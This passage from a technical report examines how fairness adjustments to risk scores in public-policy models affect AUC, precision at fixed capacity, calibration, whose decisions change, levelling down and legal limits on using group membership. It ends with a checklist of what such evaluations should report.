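That estimate is probably too low. Under the rule, the larger reduction in the equalized odds gap in MFOpt's two poverty experiments should lower AUC 1.8 times as much as the smaller one. The measured loss was about three times as large, though the two experiments were in different states. MFOpt also narrows three gaps at once and moves people at random, whereas the rule describes a single shift.

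The other choice was to measure disparity with the worst-bin gap. With 50 equally full bins, the unadjusted scores in the original example have a worst-bin gap for demographic parity of only 0.016, close to Hsu and colleagues' starting value of 0.017 on income. Yet the two groups' selection rates at the 50% threshold differ by 0.132.

The worst-bin gap can also fall a lot without much effect on decisions. Suppose two groups of equal size each have 2% of their members in every bin, except that group A has 3% in bin 25 and 1% in bin 26. Moving 0.5% of group A from bin 25 to bin 26 reduces the worst-bin gap from 0.01 to 0.005. The difference in selection rates changes only at the threshold between those two bins, and the AUC changes by no more than about 0.0001. Real score distributions can contain many such irregularities, especially in small samples.

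To test whether a large fall in disparity really requires only a small loss of AUC, a researcher could run the same adjustment at several tolerances down to zero and plot the AUC loss against the gap in selection rates or error rates at the thresholds that matter. A curve that starts flat and steepens gradually would suggest that shifts account for most of the fall in disparity. A steep rise as the gap nears zero would suggest that the method has started to discard information about the better-predicted group.

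## Checking what the AUC figure leaves out

An adjustment that barely changes AUC can still make an agency's decisions worse, change what a score means, or take positive decisions away from one group without helping another. Using a different threshold for each group doesn't change the AUC of the scores at all, however much it changes the decisions. An agency therefore needs several other figures before it can conclude that an adjustment does little harm.

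### Performance at the available capacity

Many agencies can help only a fixed number of people, so they select the highest scorers until the places run out. AUC gives equal weight to every possible selection rate, but such an agency uses only one. It cares mainly about precision, the share of positives among the people it selects. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) points out that once the number of places is fixed, precision determines both the TPR and accuracy. Accuracy can make a loss of precision look small. If an agency selects 10% of people and its precision falls by two percentage points, accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, because accuracy also counts the 90% whom the agency rejects.

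The previous section's worked example had two equally large groups with base rates of 0.45 and 0.35. Suppose the agency has places for 10% of people and removes the offset between the groups' scores:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.858 | 0.856 |
| Precision | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| TPR in group A | 0.268 | 0.231 |
| TPR in group B | 0.185 | 0.231 |
| Share of group A selected | 13.0% | 11.1% |
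| Share of group B selected | 7.0% | 8.9% |

Here the small AUC loss is a good guide, because precision also hardly changes. Real data are less predictable. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (*Resource-constrained Fairness*, 2024) measured the loss of precision on six datasets at every selection rate from 1% to 100%. At each rate, they compared the people selected by a common threshold with the same number selected by group thresholds. On Adult, demographic parity lowered precision by 0.025 on average, and equal opportunity (equal TPRs) lowered it by 0.009.

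The loss depended heavily on the selection rate. It was largest at low rates on Adult and three other datasets, at medium rates on one and at high rates on another. A high AUC did not prevent a large loss, as the model with the highest AUC (0.957, on a set of celebrity photos) also had the largest average loss under demographic parity (0.069).

When capacity is limited, requiring equal opportunity can greatly reduce the number of correct selections if the model is much less accurate for one group. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, proved that the ratio of correct selections without the requirement to correct selections with it then has no upper limit. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are positives. The model identifies the positives in group A perfectly but can't distinguish between people in group B, and the agency has 110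 places.

- With no fairness condition, all 110 places go to group A, and all 110 selections are correct.
- Demographic parity gives each group 55 places. About 60 selections are correct.
- Equal opportunity requires the same number of correct selections in each group. Group A gets 10 places and group B gets 100, and only 20 selections are correct.

If only 1% of each group were positive, equal opportunity could reduce the number of correct selections by a factor of about 50. Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a milder condition that counts only the positives an agency could reach in each group if it gave that group every place, which is 110 people in group A and 11 in group B. To reach the same fraction of these positives in both groups, the agency would again give each group 55 places.

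Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) show in *Operationalizing Fairness* how often an agency's limited capacity determines its threshold. They used one threshold for everyone and chose it by weighing missed positives, false alarms and the TPR gap, with at most 25% of people selected. Across 9,000 configurations on ACS income, COMPAS and diabetes data, this limit determined the threshold in 80.8% of cases overall and 86.5% of those on ACS income. When it does, giving more weight to the TPR gap has no effect.

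Singh and colleagues also conclude that standard fairness conditions lose most of their usefulness at this capacity. On ACS income, their demographic parity rule selected 17.2% of people and found 18.1% of the positives, little better than choosing at random. This is weak evidence against group thresholds because their rule seems to have discarded most of the information in the scores. Taking the highest scorers from each group would normally do much better than chance.

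### Four policy programs

Rodolfa and colleagues give the best evidence that narrowing a gap between groups can reduce accuracy only slightly under a real capacity limit. They tested group-specific thresholds in four settings, three in partnership with government agencies and one using public data from DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for schools.

| Setting | What the model selects | Groups compared |
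|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of returning to jail, for mental health outreach | White, Black and Hispanic people |
| San Jose, California | Multi-unit properties, for safety inspections | Higher- and lower-income neighborhoods |
| El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of dropping out | Students much older than their classmates, and all others |
| DonorsChoose | 1,000 funding requests at risk of failing | Schools with more and fewer poor students |

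They trained models on past data, chose the thresholds on a later period and tested them on a period after that, as an agency would have to do. Before the adjustment, the TPR differed between groups by 50% or more in relative terms. Setting a separate threshold for each group substantially narrowed these differences and changed average precision by no more than one percentage point in any setting, which in Johnson County is five of the 500 people selected.

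The p-values ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. With so few test periods, the tests can't rule out a small loss, but the measured changes were too small to matter much in practice.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that limited capacity kept the loss low. When an agency selects only the highest scorers, many positives remain just below the threshold, so it can replace one positive with another. They expect larger losses when capacity is greater or when the model predicts much less well for one group. Goethals and colleagues partly agree, but they found negligible losses at very low selection rates only when the base rate was much higher than the selection rate and the model was good enough. The El Salvador program meets the first condition, since it selected about 3% of students in a country where dropout rates were between 15% and 29%.

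Hsu and colleagues present their MFOpt results as extending this work, but they measured AUC after adjusting scores, while Rodolfa and colleagues measured precision after changing thresholds.

### Eight evaluations with mixed results

Narla's September 2026 study tested group thresholds on criminal justice, lending and education data as well as ACS income. Besides the five failures already described among models with large starting gaps, the demographic parity thresholds widened the gap in three of the four cases where it started below 0.05.

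The ACS income results depend on how the study treats very small racial groups. The test set had 20,000 people, but one group had only five members and another had 25. Narla recalculated the demographic parity gap using only groups with at least 30 people:

| Model | All groups, before → after | Groups of 30 or more, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.301 → 0.114 |
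| Random forest | 0.290 → 0.193 | 0.276 → 0.177 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.302 → 0.373 | 0.302 → 0.078 |

For gradient boosting, the method appeared to fail when everyone was included, but leaving out 30 people showed that it cut the largest gap by about three quarters. This doesn't justify ignoring small groups, but five people are too few to show whether a method treats their group well, and reporting only the largest gap can hide the results for the other 19,970 people.

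The loss in accuracy also varied widely. On law school records, the thresholds cut the gap for gradient boosting from 0.342 to 0.014, and accuracy fell by 0.159. For a random forest, almost the same reduction in the gap lowered accuracy by only 0.010. Part of these losses occurred because the goal changed. The original models used the default threshold, while Fairlearn chose thresholds to maximize the average of the TPR and the true negative rate. Narla did not test the effect of that change separately.

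Narla suggests measuring the starting gap first and being wary of adjusting models that are already close to parity. This is sensible, but the evidence for a specific cut-off is weak. Narla is the study's only author and used a single random seed. Two of the eight evaluations share data. The four cases with small starting gaps come from two lending datasets, which group borrowers by income or business type, and one of the three that got worse rose only from 0.018 to 0.019. Chance would also tend to produce this pattern, because a gap that happens to measure unusually small will tend to be larger the next time.

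Rodolfa and colleagues worked with a few groups, fixed the number of people selected and chose their thresholds on fresh data. Narla used many groups, let the number selected change and chose thresholds on the training data. These differences probably explain much of the contrast between the two studies. An agency can copy the design Rodolfa and colleagues used, which is the more careful of the two.

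### Calibration

AUC depends only on the order of scores, so it can't show whether a score of 0.7 still means a 70% chance of being positive. In the worked example, removing the offset barely changes the AUC, but an adjusted score of 0.5 now means about a 40% chance of being positive in group B and still means a 50% chance in group A. Anyone who reads these scores as probabilities would overestimate the chance for group B by about ten percentage points.

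In Hsu and colleagues' poverty experiment, the method of Pleiss and colleagues raised the predictive parity gap from 0.1465 to 0.4147, even though it is designed to preserve calibration. This may be because the method gives a random part of one group the same score, which leaves fewer members of that group in the other bins. When a bin holds few people, chance alone can produce a large worst-bin gap. The gap's standard deviation across splits rose from 0.018 to 0.154, which supports this explanation. Poor calibration in the original random forest could also have contributed. The larger gap is a reason to inspect the scores, but it doesn't show that they became misleading for most people.

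This check needs new records because a gap that shrinks on the training records can still grow on others. On the poverty task, MFOpt's predictive parity gap fell from 0.1405 to 0.1319 on the training records but rose slightly on the test records. An agency should group people into score bins wide enough to hold many from both groups, then compare each group's average score in a bin with its actual share of positives. If the agency needs the adjusted scores only for ranking, it can keep the original scores for estimating risk.

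### Whose decisions change

A method can preserve accuracy by changing almost no predictions. *Fairness Theatre* tested six methods on an early warning system for students and counted how many of the 42,138 test predictions each one changed. One method changed about a third of them, while three changed none for at least one of the attributes tested. Four of the methods kept accuracy within half a percentage point of the original, but they had little effect on the gaps between groups. Without the number of changed predictions, a reader could mistake a method that did nothing for one that reduced the gaps without losing accuracy.

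A small AUC loss can also come with a large change in who is selected. In the worked example with 10,000 people, 95 of the 1,000 places move from group A to group B, yet the number of correct selections falls only from 926 to 924. The agency may have intended exactly this, but it is a large change for the people involved, and the AUC loss of 0.002 does not show it.

Two methods with similar accuracy and similar gaps can also affect different people. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) proposes reporting five things to reveal such differences: how many decisions change, in which direction, how the overall selection rate changes, which parts of the population are affected, and where unfairness remains.

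Random draws raise a separate problem, because someone who applies twice may get two different answers. A coin flip decided the outcome for 60 of the 400 people in the earlier group-threshold example, and MFOpt with the settings described earlier may move up to half the people in each bin at random. An agency should report how many decisions depend on a draw and save each person's result so it can explain the decision later.

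### Levelling down

A gap can close because the worse-off group gains, the better-off group loses, or both. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term "levelling down" for losses to the better-off group that benefit no one else. Their example is a cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than white ones. Flagging more borderline Black patients narrows the gap by finding more cancers, while flagging fewer white patients narrows it only by missing cancers that the system used to find.

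Methods that preserve accuracy tend to raise the worse-off group's rates and lower the other group's, because changing borderline decisions reduces accuracy the least and each group has some. Raising the worse-off group all the way to the other group's level would mean changing less borderline decisions, so accuracy would fall further. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that both narrowed gaps by changing both groups' rates in this way. The toolkits' usual reports don't show this because they give only the difference between the groups.

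These demonstrations don't prove that the losses were avoidable. When the number of places is fixed, one group can gain only if another loses. Goethals and colleagues proved that helping the worst-off group as much as possible then leads to equality between groups. If an agency left places empty to achieve equality, they would call that levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest where capacity is flexible, or where an adjustment makes one group's scores less informative, as the added noise did to group A's in the previous section.

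Post-processing sometimes makes every group worse off. On Lending Club loan data, Narla's gradient boosting model originally predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The adjustment brought that ratio to 0.97, close to parity. But it also raised the share of borrowers predicted to default from less than 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, although only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. The change of goal in Fairlearn's thresholds probably contributed to this. A lender that rejected everyone predicted to default would have made rejection rates nearly equal by turning away far more people in every income group.

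Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. If two groups have TPRs of 0.80 and 0.64, a minimum of 0.75 requires the agency to raise the second group's rate but gives it no reason to lower the first group's. This usually reduces accuracy more than equalizing the two rates at a value between them, and the agency has to decide how many extra false positives it will accept.

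### Legal limits on using group membership

Most of the methods in this report require a person's group as an input when making a decision, and the law may forbid that. Singh and colleagues cite Section 106 of the US Civil Rights Act of 1991, which bans different cut-off scores based on race or sex in employment tests. The section also bans adjusting the scores on that basis, so replacing group thresholds with a method like MFOpt would not avoid it. Singh and colleagues argue that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act imposes similar limits on lenders.

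Narla notes that other federal civil rights laws may apply to schools and health programs that receive federal funding, but doesn't determine whether they cover a particular system. The four-fifths rule treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. It is an employment guideline that credit law doesn't adopt, so a lending model that meets it could still be unlawful.

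In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. An agency may therefore need a specific legal basis even to hold the labels these methods require. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down fails to serve equality law's aim of improving the position of disadvantaged groups, so closing a gap may not be enough to justify an adjustment.

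One response is to use a single threshold for everyone, as Singh and colleagues do. At 25% capacity, this left a TPR gap of 0.254 between men and women on ACS income. Another is *CAFP*, which runs the model twice for each person, once with each value of the protected attribute, and averages the two scores. If a model gives someone 0.60 as a man and 0.50 as a woman, their final score is 0.55, so the agency doesn't need to know their sex when it scores them.

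On Adult, COMPAS and German credit data, *CAFP* reduced the demographic parity gap by up to 38% and kept accuracy within half a percentage point. Its averaging removes only the direct effect of the protected attribute. Occupation, working hours and other features can still carry information about sex, which helps explain why most of the gap remained. The base model must also take the protected attribute as an input, so a lawyer would still need to review the whole system.

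### What to report

A report on the cost of an adjustment should state:

- the task, population and year, the groups compared, and the number of test records in the smallest group
- the AUC before and after, calculated in the same way, with the spread of the paired differences
- precision at the agency's actual capacity, and each group's selection rate, TPR and FPR before and after
- the tolerance requested and the gap that remained on new records
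- how well scores match actual shares of positives in each group
- how many decisions changed in each direction, and how many depended on a random draw
- whether the method needs group membership at decision time, and the legal basis for using it
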